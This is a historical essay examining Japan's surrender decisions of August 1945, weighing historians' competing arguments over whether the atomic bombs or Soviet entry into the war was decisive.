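
Suzuki, Togo and Yonai wanted to ask only for the first condition. The ban on occupation was the most important of the other three because, as Frank observes, it would have secured the imperial system and Hirohito's throne. Without foreign troops in the country, Japan would not have had to rely on an Allied promise to preserve them.

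During the meeting, the council learned that a second atomic bomb had been dropped, this time on Nagasaki. It killed at least 39,000 people immediately. After about two hours the council was still split three to three, and the question went to the cabinet. According to the Survey, nine ministers favoured surrendering with one condition, three wanted four conditions, and three took positions in between. By 8 p.m. the cabinet had still not reached the unanimous decision it needed.

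What happened in private that day is less certain. The Survey says that Suzuki saw the emperor at about 7 a.m. and that within a couple of hours the two had decided to accept the Potsdam terms. On this account, the later meetings only made the decision legal. But Suzuki then told Kido that the council had agreed on the four conditions, perhaps because these were the least that all six members would accept. This alarmed Konoe and Mamoru Shigemitsu, a former foreign minister, who thought the Allies would treat such an offer as a refusal. Shigemitsu saw Kido that afternoon, and Kido then persuaded Hirohito to support the offer with one condition.

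Hasegawa credits much of the planning to less senior men, including Sakomizu and Takagi. The Survey's witnesses probably described the day as more orderly than it was. If the emperor and the prime minister had settled the matter by nine in the morning, it is hard to see why anyone had to lobby Kido and Hirohito in the afternoon.

The plan was to hold a conference where the council would show the emperor that it was deadlocked, and then ask him to decide.

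### The first imperial decision

The six and Baron Kiichiro Hiranuma, president of the Privy Council, met Hirohito in the palace air-raid shelter on the night of 9–10 August. The Survey's witnesses remembered the conference lasting from 11:30 p.m. until about 3 a.m. JACAR's *Parliamentary official meeting historical material At air-raid shelter in Imperial Court* (1945), a record dated 9–10 August 1945 in Japan's digital archive of Asian historical records, gives the times as 11:55 p.m. to 2:10 a.m. and is the more reliable source.

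Each man gave his opinion. Umezu admitted that Soviet entry was "unfavorable" but insisted that Ketsu-go could still succeed. Zenshiro Hoshina, a naval official who was present, wrote in his 1975 memoirs that Anami hinted at civil war. Hiranuma spoke about the worsening situation at home, especially the food supply. Suzuki then said that they could not agree and asked the emperor to state his wish.

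Hirohito sided with Togo. In Sakomizu's later paraphrase, Hirohito said that continuing the war would destroy the nation and that the military had fallen far short of its plans. The full cabinet, including Anami, ratified the decision unanimously before dawn. At about 7 a.m. on 10 August, the government cabled its offer through Switzerland.

Togo had wanted the one remaining condition to protect only the emperor and the imperial house, which a constitutional monarchy could have satisfied. Hiranuma objected, and Hirohito accepted his broader wording. The State Department's *Secretary of State's Reply to Japan's Qualified Acceptance of Surrender* (1945) quotes the resulting message, in which Japan accepted the declaration on the understanding that it contained no demand "which prejudices the prerogatives of His Majesty as a sovereign ruler". Burr, following Hasegawa, reads this as a claim to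 the emperor's full powers as a living god, unlimited by any law.

### The American reply and the second decision

Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing on 10 August, though General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, was planning to use a third bomb some time after the 17th. Byrnes's answer, sent on 11 August, placed the authority of the emperor and the government under the Allied supreme commander, without accepting or rejecting Japan's condition. Byrnes (1945) wrote that "the freely expressed will of the Japanese people" would decide the country's ultimate form of government, and that Allied troops would stay until they had achieved the purposes of the Potsdam Declaration.

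A Japanese reader who wanted peace could take this to mean that the people might keep their emperor. In a State Department letter, *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* (1945), Byrnes wrote that Tokyo had apparently not told the Japanese people of its surrender offer, and that American stations had been broadcasting the offer and his reply since noon.

Officials in Tokyo picked up the broadcast early on 12 August. Umezu and Toyoda sent the emperor a memorandum warning that acceptance would make Japan virtually a "slave nation". According to Takagi's diary, Hirohito rebuked them for jumping to conclusions. When the cabinet discussed the reply on 13 August, thirteen ministers favoured acceptance and three opposed it. Suzuki argued that the terms offered a "dim hope in the dark" of preserving the emperor. Anami said that Japan still had some power to fight.

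The cabinet was deadlocked again, and this time the chiefs of staff tried to keep the question from reaching the emperor. The government needed their signatures to request another imperial conference, and both refused to sign. They stayed up all night pressing Togo to ask the Americans for a clearer answer. He would not, because he thought the Allies would treat the request as a rejection. But the emperor could call a conference himself, and at about 8 a.m. on 14 August Suzuki went to him privately and asked him to call one.

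Hirohito met the whole cabinet and the chiefs of staff later that morning. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey puts the meeting at 10 a.m., while an account published in 1948 by Hiroshi Shimomura, the government's director of information, gives 10:50. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda spoke against the American terms once more. Hirohito said he found the terms acceptable, asked the government to draft an announcement ending the war, and offered to read it to the nation himself. The cabinet then formally accepted the terms. A note in Dodis (1945), the Swiss collection of diplomatic documents, records that Japan's envoy delivered the acceptance at 8:10 that evening, Swiss time, which was early on 15 August in Tokyo.

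### The coup attempt and the broadcast

Hirohito recorded his speech in advance. On the night of 14 August a group of army officers tried to seize the palace and find the recording before anyone could broadcast it. They failed, and Frank thinks they never had much chance. Anami killed himself early the next morning.

At noon on 15 August the Japanese public heard Emperor Hirohito announce the end of the war, in a speech that never used the word "surrender". The commanders in China and the southern area, who together commanded a quarter to a third of all Japanese servicemen, had declared they would not comply with the surrender, and Hirohito had to send personal emissaries to persuade them. Japan's representatives signed the surrender documents aboard the American battleship *Missouri*, in Tokyo harbour, on 2 September.

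## How strong is the case that the atomic bombs were decisive?

In his 1998 article "The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender", the diplomatic historian Sadao Asada argued that Hiroshima turned the emperor, the foreign minister and the prime minister towards immediate surrender before any of them knew that the Soviet Union would attack. He thought Japan would have been extremely unlikely to surrender in August 1945 without the atomic bombs. Richard Frank reached a similar view a year later in his book *Downfall*, calling Soviet entry into the war "a reinforcing but not fundamental reason" for the emperor's intervention.

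Asada believed the bomb was the greater shock because it came without warning and struck Japan itself, while the Soviets attacked Manchuria. Hasegawa answers that American bombers had been burning Japanese cities for months without changing the government's policy. He thinks the leaders would have sacrificed millions more people to keep the *kokutai*, and that they worried about the bombed cities mainly because the survivors might revolt.

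Frank's argument is narrower than Asada's. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War*, he argues that someone with authority had to decide to surrender and the armed forces then had to obey. Hirohito made the decision, and Frank holds that the bombs led him to make it. He thinks Soviet entry into the war mattered most for the obedience of commanders on the Asian mainland. If he is right, the case that the bombs were decisive depends largely on why Hirohito chose to surrender.

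Tokyo learned of the Soviet attack at about 4 a.m. on 9 August, less than three days after the Hiroshima bomb. The bomb could have affected Japan's leaders without the Soviet attack also influencing them only during that interval. Historians have therefore argued in detail about a few conversations on 7 and 8 August, most of which we know about from people who described them years later.

### The cabinet meeting and telegram 993

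According to Asada, Togo told the cabinet on 7 August that the new weapon gave the military "ample grounds for ending the war", and proposed that Japan consider surrendering at once on the Potsdam terms. Frank makes the same claim in his book, but Hasegawa found that Frank took it from Asada, so it is not independent evidence.

Togo did not mention a proposal in his memoirs or in the notes he wrote in September 1945. When an interviewer asked him about it, he said he had reported the broadcasts in which the United States threatened to drop atomic bombs on other places unless Japan accepted peace.

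Hasegawa and Asada argued about this in a published exchange of letters, *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*. Asada's source was the *Shusen Shiroku*, the Foreign Ministry's postwar collection of documents on the surrender. Hasegawa pointed out that the claim appears only in the editor's commentary, and that none of the documents in that chapter supports it. Asada replied that the editor, Ken Kurihara, was an outstanding archivist who "presumably had access" to Togo. That is a reason to take Kurihara's commentary seriously, but the commentary can't replace a document, especially when Togo's own accounts differ from it.

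The collection has also proved unreliable on why the Supreme War Council did not meet on 8 August. Its explanation was that a member was unavailable, but a later reprint dropped this, according to Chijiwa's *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States*, a study from Japan's defence research institute. Asada called the delay "criminal", while Hasegawa took it as a sign that the leaders felt no great urgency. Both arguments are weaker if the explanation was wrong.

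Somebody probably did bring up the Potsdam terms at the meeting on 7 August, since Sakomizu's 1964 memoirs mention an argument for accepting them. The speaker may have been Togo. But the army objected, nobody pressed the point, and the cabinet did not change its policy.

At 3:40 that afternoon Togo sent the telegram that pressed Ambassador Sato for a Soviet reply, no. 993, to which Hasegawa gives great weight. Togo wrote it at the time, to his own ambassador, with no occupation authorities to satisfy. It also records something he did, whereas most of the other evidence is what people later said they had thought. If Togo had already decided to surrender to the Allies, he would hardly have needed an answer about Prince Konoe's mission so urgently. Yonai was waiting too. Chijiwa quotes him telling Takagi on 8 August that they should hear from the Soviets "today or tomorrow".

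The telegram shows that Togo was seeking Soviet mediation, but it does not prove all that Hasegawa claims, because Togo might have hoped to use that mediation to surrender on something close to the Potsdam terms. When an interviewer suggested a version of this after the war, Togo agreed, though Hasegawa thinks he did so without conviction. The telegram also suggests that the bomb had made Togo more anxious to end the war.

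Frank has since conceded much of this point. In *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, his 2006 commentary on Hasegawa's book, he agrees that Hiroshima made Togo and his allies try harder in Moscow but did not make them accept the Potsdam terms. He objects only that Hasegawa has no evidence that Kido and the emperor thought the same way.

### What the emperor told Kido and Togo

Kido spent 35 minutes with Hirohito early in the afternoon of 7 August. He wrote in his diary that the emperor gave his view of how to deal with the situation and asked various questions, but he didn't record what the view was. Under interrogation in 1949, Kido recalled the emperor saying that "we must bow to the inevitable" and end the war without delay, regardless of his own safety. On this basis, Asada wrote that from that day on Hirohito was "Japan's foremost peace advocate".

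Hasegawa distrusts the story because Kido worked hard after the war to present the emperor as the man who had saved his people. The story also fits badly with Hirohito's earlier behaviour. On 30 July, when he already had a copy of the Potsdam Declaration, his chief concern was the safety of the sacred treasures that symbolised the imperial house. Incendiary raids killed more than 10,000 Japanese between the declaration and Hiroshima, and he did not offer to sacrifice himself for them. Frank also stops short of calling Hirohito the foremost peace advocate.

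Kido's conduct is another reason for doubt. On the afternoon of 9 August, when Suzuki brought him the offer with four conditions, Kido at first approved it, although the Allies were almost certain to refuse. That would have been odd if the emperor had told him two days earlier to end the war whatever the consequences for himself. Frank suggests that Kido liked the offer because the army had agreed to it, so the troops would probably obey. This is plausible, but it would still mean that Kido put the army's agreement ahead of a quick peace.

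On the other side, Hasegawa cites the emperor's aide-de-camp, Shigeru Hasunuma, who testified that the bomb did not seem to affect Hirohito greatly, because too little was known about Hiroshima on 8 and 9 August. In letters to Hasegawa, Asada dismisses Hasunuma as a minor figure compared with Kido and Togo, and adds that Hirohito, as a scientist, understood what the weapon could do. Hasunuma, like Kido, was speaking after the event, so his testimony contradicts Kido's but does not disprove it.

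The emperor's talk with Togo on 8 August is better evidence. Hirohito told Togo that the bomb made it harder to fight on, and that Japan must not miss the chance to end the war "by bargaining for more favorable conditions". When Asada quoted this in English, he added "with the Allied powers" in brackets after "bargaining". Hasegawa notes that the bracketed words are not in the Japanese version of Asada's article, and that the only government Japan was trying to bargain with that day was the Soviet one. Hirohito's hope for "more favorable conditions" also suggests that he had not accepted the Potsdam terms as they stood.

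Asada and Hasegawa both believed that Togo and the emperor met in the morning, but the emperor's official annals, published in 2014, put the meeting at 4:40 p.m. Chijiwa points out that at noon Tokyo had received a telegram from Sato saying that Molotov would see him at 11 p.m. Japanese time. So when Togo and the emperor met, they were expecting the Soviet answer in about six hours. Chijiwa doubts that they would have given up on Moscow without waiting one more day for it, and suggests that Sato's telegram may have been the reason they met.

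This is an inference from the timing, since no record shows them discussing the telegram. Togo also told an interviewer after the war that he had advised the emperor that day to accept the Potsdam terms. But the new time makes Hasegawa's reading more likely than it was when he proposed it. On either reading, Hirohito gave the bomb as his reason for wanting to end the war quickly.

### Suzuki's decision on the night of 8 August

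Asada's evidence about Prime Minister Suzuki comes from Sakomizu's 1973 memoirs. According to the memoirs, Suzuki said late on 8 August that he would give his views on ending the war at the next day's council, now that the Hiroshima bomb was known to be atomic. Asada concluded that the "hitherto vacillating and sphinx-like Suzuki" had made up his mind before he heard about the Soviet attack.

The 1964 memoirs describe the evening differently. Sakomizu passed on a report about the bomb from Dr Nishina, and Suzuki told him to arrange meetings of the council and the cabinet for the next day to discuss ending the war. Sakomizu worked on the arrangements until 2 a.m. and went to bed thinking about Sato's meeting with Molotov. Hasegawa prefers this version because its timing fits the recollection of the journalist who telephoned with news of the Soviet attack. He infers that Suzuki, like everybody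 else, was still hoping for Soviet mediation.

Suzuki's biography supports Hasegawa. It says that after Hiroshima Suzuki saw no alternative to ending the war, but that he was "finally convinced that the moment had at last arrived" to act only when he heard of the Soviet invasion. Hasegawa accuses Asada of ignoring this passage.

Yet the 1964 version still supports Asada's case. In both sets of memoirs, Suzuki responds to confirmation of the atomic bomb by calling his colleagues together to discuss ending the war, before the Soviet attack. Hasegawa replies that this was not the meeting held on 9 August, because the council's rules required a new summons after the attack. That may be right, but a new summons does not change what Suzuki had set out to do the night before. The evidence doesn't show which terms he meant to propose, or whether he would have pushed for a decision while still waiting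 for Moscow's answer.

### The "new and most cruel bomb"

In his broadcast of 15 August, the emperor told the nation that the enemy had begun to use "a new and most cruel bomb". He did not mention the Soviet Union. Frank treats the emperor's statements from that August as the best guide to his motives, and the broadcast was by far the most prominent of them.

Hasegawa counted twelve statements from the time in which the emperor and other leaders explained the surrender. Two cited only the bomb, three only Soviet entry, and seven both. In *Racing the Enemy*, a review of Hasegawa's book, the historian Michael Kort (2006) objects that this treats all documents as equal, giving an offhand remark from Suzuki to a navy doctor the same weight as the most important speech of Hirohito's life. Frank adds that other people's opinions reveal little about what the emperor thought, and that if the count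 undermines the case for the bomb, it also undermines the case for Soviet entry.

Kort is right that counting documents settles very little. But an important speech is not necessarily a candid account of why the speaker acted. Sakomizu drafted this one, and the cabinet revised it, to persuade a public that had expected to fight on. It presented surrender as a way of saving human civilisation as well as Japan. Kort himself concedes that its truthfulness on key points is questionable.

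The emperor's separate message to the armed forces on 17 August cited Soviet entry into the war but not the bomb. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay has a good explanation: overseas commanders were refusing to surrender, and the Red Army threatened them directly while the atomic bomb did not. But if Hirohito chose his reasons to suit his listeners then, he may have done the same in his 15 August broadcast, whose audience was mostly civilians who had spent months under American bombers and had little reason to worry about Manchuria.

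Hirohito's private remarks would be more useful than his public ones. Asada and Frank both report that he cited the atomic bomb at the imperial conference on the night of 9–10 August. Hasegawa traced this to a single source, the diary of Lieutenant Colonel Masahiko Takeshita, who was not in the room and presumably heard about the conference from Anami, his brother-in-law. None of the participants whose accounts survive recalled any mention of the bomb. Frank replies that the diary is accurate about many other events and that Japan's official military history accepted the entry. He also stresses that no account of the conference has the emperor mentioning the Soviets. On 14 August, speaking to senior officers, Hirohito mentioned both Soviet entry and the enemy's "scientific power", by then a common euphemism for the bomb.

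Frank also points to a letter that Hirohito wrote to his son, the crown prince, shortly after the formal surrender. He blamed the defeat on armed forces that had underestimated the British and Americans and valued spirit above science, and he didn't mention the Soviets. Because the letter was private, it is less suspect than the broadcast. But Hirohito was explaining why Japan had lost the war, not why he ended it on 10 August. He could have written the same letter if radar and bombers had beaten Japan without any atomic weapon.

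### A way to stop without admitting defeat

A subtler argument is that the bomb helped bring about surrender by giving Japan's leaders an excuse. They could blame defeat on a new invention rather than on the army. The Japan Times (2016) describes the view that military leaders could claim they had not lost the war on the battlefield and were surrendering to spare the people. Suzuki said after the war that the bomb had provided "an extremely favorable opportunity to commence peace talks".

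Some leaders welcomed an excuse to surrender, but the bomb was not the only one available. Yonai told Takagi on 12 August that the atomic bombs and Soviet entry were both "in a way a godsend", because the government could now stop the war without admitting that it feared unrest at home. Konoe said much the same about the Soviet invasion alone, which he thought might help to control the army.

The argument is also more convincing for men who already wanted peace than for those who were resisting it. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda had the excuse from 9 August, but they were still speaking against the American terms on 14 August. The excuse may have made defeat easier for them to bear once the emperor had decided, but there is little sign that it led them to agree beforehand.

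### Did the bomb make Ketsu-go useless?

Ketsu-go required an American invasion. In *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, Frank explains how carefully the Japanese had prepared for one. They reasoned that the Americans would land only within range of land-based fighters, calculated that range from Okinawa, and correctly predicted a landing in southern Kyushu. By August they had fourteen divisions and eleven brigades on the island. But if the Americans could destroy Japan from the air without landing, these troops would have nobody to fight, and the army would have nothing to offer, in Frank's words, "but national suicide".

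Suzuki said almost exactly this in December 1945. He told his interrogators that the council had expected the Americans to land and had kept to its plan for a decisive battle until the atomic bomb fell. The council then concluded, he said, that an enemy with such a weapon would no longer need to land, and that it would be best to seek peace.

Hasegawa makes three objections to this testimony. Japanese nouns do not distinguish singular from plural, so Suzuki may have been talking about both bombs, in which case his testimony is not evidence about the days before the Soviet attack. Suzuki was also comparing atomic bombing with ordinary bombing, not with Soviet entry. And Frank discounts other officers' testimony because they gave it years later, but relies on Suzuki's, which also came after the surrender. This last objection is a little unfair, because Suzuki testified four months after the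 surrender and the officers about four years after it.

The more serious difficulty is that the people in charge of Ketsu-go did not agree with Suzuki. Anami kept insisting that the army could inflict terrible losses on an invasion force. In September 1945 the army's Bureau of Military Affairs reported that atomic bombs would be extremely hard to use on a battlefield, where opposing forces would be close together and units scattered. The bureau had been convinced that the bombs "would not directly affect our preparations for homeland defense". The army was also right to expect that the Americans would keep planning to invade, because American planners never replaced the landings with atomic bombing alone.

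The emperor's reasoning does not fit Frank's argument well either. At the conference on 9–10 August he complained that the army lacked weapons for its new divisions and that the defences near Tokyo were weak. These complaints suggest that he expected an invasion and thought it would succeed. If he had believed that the bomb made a landing unnecessary, the coastal defences would hardly have mattered. At least one member of the council, Suzuki, did hold this view before the surrender. He told the cabinet on 13 August that atomic bombs had nullified the usual methods of homeland defence, but he was not one of the three members who had to give up Ketsu-go.

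### Nagasaki

The Americans would have needed many bombs to replace an invasion, and after Hiroshima Japanese officers doubted that they had that many. Dropping a second bomb three days later was the obvious way to prove the officers wrong.

At the council meeting interrupted by the news of Nagasaki, Anami told the others not to base their decisions on the assumption that more atomic bombs would fall. In cabinet that afternoon, he said that the Americans might have more than a hundred and that Tokyo could be next. In fact, the Americans expected to produce only seven before November.

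Frank thinks historians have overlooked the importance of this change. Anami undercut his own main argument for fighting on when he said the Americans had a large stockpile, and the emperor would have been alarmed to hear that the army believed this. Frank also cites Toyoda's recollection that the council began the morning in a "bullish" mood about continuing the war. Its members did not agree on any terms until later in the meeting, after the news of Nagasaki.

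But they agreed only on keeping the emperor, and Anami held to his four conditions in the cabinet even after his remark about a hundred bombs. Hasegawa adds that neither Togo nor Toyoda mentioned Nagasaki in their later accounts of the discussion, and that, according to the official history of Imperial General Headquarters, there is no record of anyone treating its effect seriously. Asada himself judged the second bomb "unnecessary to induce Japan to surrender", though he thought it probably had "confirmatory effects".

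Nagasaki may still have influenced the emperor, who came round to the one-condition offer in a private talk with Kido late that afternoon. Nobody knows what the two men said. They may have discussed the bomb, but they may also have discussed the Soviet invasion, the food supply or Shigemitsu's warning that the Allies would refuse four conditions.

### What survives of the case

Asada's strongest claim, that Hiroshima had turned Japan's leaders towards surrender on the Potsdam terms before the Soviet attack, does not hold up. It depends on an editor's comment, words that Kido remembered four years later and a phrase in brackets, while telegrams from the time show that the government was still waiting for Moscow. Asada also quoted Kido and Sakomizu as saying that the bomb alone could have ended the war. But in 1967 Kido credited the bombs and Soviet entry together, and Sakomizu wrote in his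 memoirs that the Soviet attack felt like the ground collapsing under him.

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that by 8 August the bomb had made Togo, Suzuki and probably the emperor want to end the war sooner. Suzuki had by then called a meeting to discuss how to end it, and Hasegawa accepts that the bomb increased their sense of urgency.

Frank has changed his position as well. In 2006 he wrote that Hasegawa's book had convinced him that the emperor's decision did more than the atomic bombs to break the military leaders' resistance in Tokyo. He still ranks the bombs above Soviet entry as an influence on Hirohito, but admits that the record contains "no definitive answer" about the emperor's motives. This is partly because the government systematically destroyed its papers before the occupation forces arrived. Asada is right that this destruction makes omissions in the surviving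 documents hard to interpret, but it doesn't favor either side.

The events of 6 to 9 August also do not show that the bomb would have failed by itself. Hasegawa stresses that nobody took decisive action for three days after Hiroshima. But Suzuki did not receive Nishina's report, which confirmed that the bomb was atomic, until the evening of 8 August. The Soviet Union declared war a few hours later, so Japan's leaders had less than a night to respond to the confirmed atomic bomb alone.

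## How strong is the case that Soviet entry was decisive?

Hasegawa's explanation of the surrender is more qualified than summaries tend to suggest. In his 2007 essay, he argues that Soviet entry influenced Japan's decision more than Hiroshima did, and that Nagasaki hardly influenced it at all. But he does not think any of these events was a "knock-out punch", since Japan's leaders knew about all three by the afternoon of 9 August and were still deadlocked. In his view, the immediate cause of the surrender was the emperor's decision, which a small group of officials and courtiers engineered, and Soviet entry gave that group a stronger reason to accept the Potsdam terms than the bombs did.

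Kido said after the war that the peace and war parties had been evenly balanced, and that the atomic bomb helped to tip the scale towards peace. Hasegawa adds that Soviet entry then toppled the scale. There is good evidence that Soviet entry mattered to the men around the emperor, but much weaker evidence that it mattered more to them than the bomb.

### A lost mediator and a possible occupier

Soviet entry could have pushed Japan towards surrender in two ways. The simpler is that it ended any hope of Soviet mediation. After the attack, the government had no reason to keep putting off its answer to the Potsdam Declaration. It could only accept the Allied terms in some form or fight on. The journalist who telephoned Togo with the news remembered him repeatedly asking whether it was true. Togo's deputy, Shunichi Matsumoto, later described Togo's rage, and Hasegawa thinks Togo pressed for the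 Potsdam terms partly to make up for his mistake in trusting the Soviets.

Japan's leaders also feared that the Soviet Union would occupy part of the country, or at least gain a say in its future, and that communism would end the monarchy. Before 9 August they had seen Moscow as their best hope and resented the Americans for demanding unconditional surrender. Afterwards it seemed safer to surrender to the Americans. On 13 August, when Anami asked for more time to consider Byrnes's reply, Suzuki refused. He said that if Japan missed its chance that day, the Soviets would take Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, as well as Manchuria, Korea and southern Sakhalin. He added, "We must end the war when we can deal with the United States."

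Suzuki's remark is the clearest evidence of this fear, but he made it three days after the emperor's first decision, so it explains the hurry to accept Byrnes's reply better than Hirohito's intervention on the night of 9–10 August. Shigemitsu's talk with Kido on the afternoon of 9 August came early enough that it could have influenced that intervention. According to Hasegawa, Shigemitsu stressed what further Soviet expansion would mean for the imperial household, shortly before Kido persuaded the emperor.

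Neither mechanism requires Japan to have lost a battle in Manchuria. This matters because Frank objects that the emperor decided before any accurate report of the fighting there had reached Tokyo. Hasegawa can accept this, since the declaration of war was enough to end the hope of mediation, and Tokyo knew of it before dawn on 9 August. The objection is stronger against the argument from fear of occupation, because how soon the Soviets might reach Japan depended on how the fighting went, which nobody in Tokyo could have known that day.

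### Who expected the attack?

Asada argues that Soviet entry was the lesser shock because the Japanese army had expected it. In his exchange of letters with Hasegawa, he points out that the army had carefully monitored Soviet troops and equipment moving towards Manchuria, and Hasegawa accepts that it had.

The General Staff's forecasts partly support him. On 8 June, the imperial conference adopted an assessment that the Soviet Union might attack in the summer or autumn of 1945. By the end of June, Soviet forces in the Far East were far stronger than in 1941, and the staff calculated that they could be ready for war by August. In early July, however, the staff revised its forecast and expected large-scale operations only after February 1946, perhaps with some preliminary action in Manchuria in September. It considered an attack in 1945 "unlikely" but called for "extreme vigilance" in August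 and September.

At a meeting in late July, Colonel Suenari Shiraki warned that the Soviet Union might attack as early as 10 August (it attacked on 9 August). Colonel Suetaka Tanemura, who headed the section responsible for overall war policy and badly wanted to keep the Soviets neutral, told him he was exaggerating. "Stalin is not so stupid as to attack Japan hastily," Tanemura said. He thought Stalin would wait until the Americans had landed. Tanemura's section had close ties to the army's powerful Bureau of Military Affairs, and his view prevailed.

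On 8 August, the day before the invasion, the bureau was still working out how to respond if Moscow demanded that Japan withdraw from the Asian mainland. The army preferred to agree, in order to keep the Soviets neutral or even bring them into the war against the United States and Britain.

Asada is right that the army had foreseen a Soviet attack, and Hasegawa is right that the officers who made policy did not expect one that August. Frank likewise says that senior officers had convinced themselves the Soviets would wait until 1946, "an obvious case of believing that what you wished would be so". But the degree of surprise tells us less about whether Soviet entry was decisive than either side supposes, because people can be astonished by an event and carry on as before, or expect a disaster for months and still give up when it arrives.

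Frank makes a related argument that Japan had already written off Manchuria. On 9 June Umezu told the emperor that the Kwantung Army, Japan's force there, had shrunk to a skeleton force and would run out of ammunition after its first major battle. The army secretly planned to abandon all of Manchuria except a small triangle along the Korean border. Frank compares this to defending the United States by retreating to Florida, Georgia and parts of the neighbouring states.

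Hasegawa denies that the army had accepted the loss of Manchuria, but Frank has better evidence that it had. This weakens Hasegawa's theory less than it seems to, because the army could do without Manchuria but had been counting on Soviet neutrality. The Army Ministry told the occupation authorities after the war that Japan had been prepared to give up Manchuria to keep the Soviet Union out.

### Kawabe's diary and the officers' testimony

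Lieutenant General Torashiro Kawabe, the deputy chief of the Army General Staff, wrote in his diary on 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, that reports of the new weapon had seriously disturbed him and that the military situation was getting harder. He added, "We must be tenacious and fight on." Kawabe had campaigned for the Foreign Ministry to secure Soviet neutrality. On 9 August, after the Soviet attack, he began his entry with "The Soviets have finally risen!" and admitted that his judgement had been wrong.

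Hasegawa concludes that the Soviet attack shocked Kawabe much more. He notes that on 7 August Kawabe used the word *shigeki*, a stimulus or jolt, rather than *shogeki*, a shock. One choice of word is weak evidence for that conclusion. Kawabe was also comparing an event that Tokyo only half understood then with a declaration of war, whose meaning was obvious at once.

Frank replies that even if the Soviet attack shocked Kawabe more, it did not make him want to surrender. In the same entry Kawabe wrote that Japan had no choice but to keep fighting, for the honour of the race. He proposed to declare martial law, dismiss the cabinet and set up a military dictatorship, and Anami liked the plan. Hasegawa answers that honour was the only reason Kawabe had left to fight, because the attack had destroyed the assumption on which his strategy rested. Hasegawa may be right, but Kawabe was still planning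 to continue the war, so he had not yet been coerced. He gave up on 10 August, writing "Alas, everything is over" after he learned what the emperor had decided.

In November 1949 an interviewer for the American occupation authorities asked Kawabe whether the bomb or Soviet entry had done more to end the war. He said that the army had learned only gradually how terrible the destruction of Hiroshima was, and that people in Tokyo had grown used to air raids. The Soviet attack was "a great shock when it actually came", because the army had long imagined the vast Soviet forces in Europe turning on Japan. But he concluded that the two shocks had followed so closely that he could not say which was more decisive. Hasegawa acknowledges that this conclusion does not support his argument.

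Admiral Toyoda, the navy chief of staff, was more definite, telling American interrogators that Soviet participation "did more to hasten the surrender" than the atomic bombs. He said that once the Soviets had entered the war, the military could no longer draw up a reasonable plan of operations, and it was time to accept the Potsdam terms. Frank discounts Toyoda's and Kawabe's statements because the two men made them years later. Hasegawa replies that these men had nothing to gain by stressing the Soviet attack, and that their American questioners would rather have heard about the bomb.

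This is a fair answer to the suspicion that they were lying, but it doesn't show that they remembered correctly. Toyoda's conduct in August 1945 does not match his account. He was still opposing the American terms on 14 August, so if the Soviet attack had convinced him that it was time to accept them, he did not say so for five days. Anami's secretary, Colonel Saburo Hayashi, testified that Soviet entry had strengthened Anami's wish to end the war quickly, yet Anami was also still opposing the terms on 14 August.

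### Ketsu-go with a second enemy

The independent scholar Ward Wilson summarizes the strategic argument in *The Winning Weapon* (2007). He argues that both of Japan's plans for better terms could still have succeeded after Hiroshima, since the Soviets might yet have agreed to mediate and the army could still have fought an invasion on the beaches. He argues that once the Soviets attacked, they could not mediate, and nobody could believe in a decisive battle against two great powers at once. Wilson quotes Kawabe telling a Supreme War Council meeting in late June that peace with the Soviet Union was one of the "fundamental conditions" for continuing the war with the United States. The council agreed at that meeting that Soviet entry would "determine the fate of the Empire".

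Wilson is plainly right about mediation, but the men in charge of Ketsu-go, including Umezu, did not concede that the plan was finished. Official army statements support both sides of the argument over Soviet entry. In September 1945 the Bureau of Military Affairs reported that it "did not directly affect our conviction" that Japan would win the battle for the homeland, though the bureau admitted that the army had not expected to fight on two fronts. The Army Ministry, answering questions from the occupation authorities, said that Soviet participation had the most direct impact on the decision to surrender.

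Geography partly supports Umezu. The Soviets had about 1.6 million men and more than 5,000 combat aircraft in the Far East, but very few ships to carry troops. Frank estimates that they could land only regiments or small divisions of light infantry. A landing on Shimushu in the northern Kuril Islands nearly ended in disaster against a modest garrison. The Soviets could not have landed anywhere near Tokyo. Wilson objects that prudent Japanese planners would have had to assume that the Americans might lend the Soviets ships.

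Hokkaido was much more exposed. Its 114,000 defenders were scattered over three areas, and they had prepared no defenses at Rumoi, where the Soviets intended to land. Frank himself thought the Soviets had a very good chance of taking the northern half of the island.

The Soviet attack therefore left the Japanese army still able to fight the Americans on Kyushu as planned. But the attack also gave the Soviets a realistic prospect of holding Japanese soil if the war dragged on. This fits the explanation based on fear of Soviet occupation better than it fits Wilson's claim that Ketsu-go had become impossible.

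Frank's broader objection is that the militarists held more power than the peace party, and their last hope was Ketsu-go, not mediation. He accepts that Soviet entry influenced Togo and the rest of the peace party more than the bombs did. But in his Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, he writes that the three top military leaders responded to the Soviet attack by endorsing plans to continue the war and abolish any vestige of civilian government. Asada agrees that the attack did not convince senior officers to surrender, and credits the emperor's decision instead.

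Hasegawa uses a similar argument against the bomb. In History News Network's *Response to Critics of My Book*, he answers a critic who believed that Nagasaki had made Anami give in. Hasegawa points out that Anami held out for five days after Nagasaki. But Anami held out just as long after the Soviet attack, and neither event changed the war party's mind. This is consistent with Hasegawa's account, since he thinks the peace party bypassed the war party through the emperor, but it means that his case, like Frank's, depends on what persuaded Hirohito and the people he listened to.

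### Three days and six hours

The best-known argument that Soviet entry was decisive is about timing. The Supreme War Council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima, but it met about six hours after news of the Soviet attack reached Tokyo. Wilson compares this with American presidents' responses to emergencies. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers met less than three hours after he learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Truman was on holiday in Missouri when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and within a day he had flown to Washington and was meeting his senior officials. Some historians reply that Hirohito was simply slow to act. Wilson answers that on 14 August, when American leaflets revealed the secret surrender negotiations to the Japanese public, Kido was with the emperor within minutes of seeing one.

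The comparison shows that Japan's government did not treat Hiroshima as an emergency on 7 or 8 August. It is weaker evidence about what prompted the 9 August meeting, because Suzuki had already asked for a meeting the night before. The army had also insisted on investigating the bomb, while a declaration of war required no investigation.

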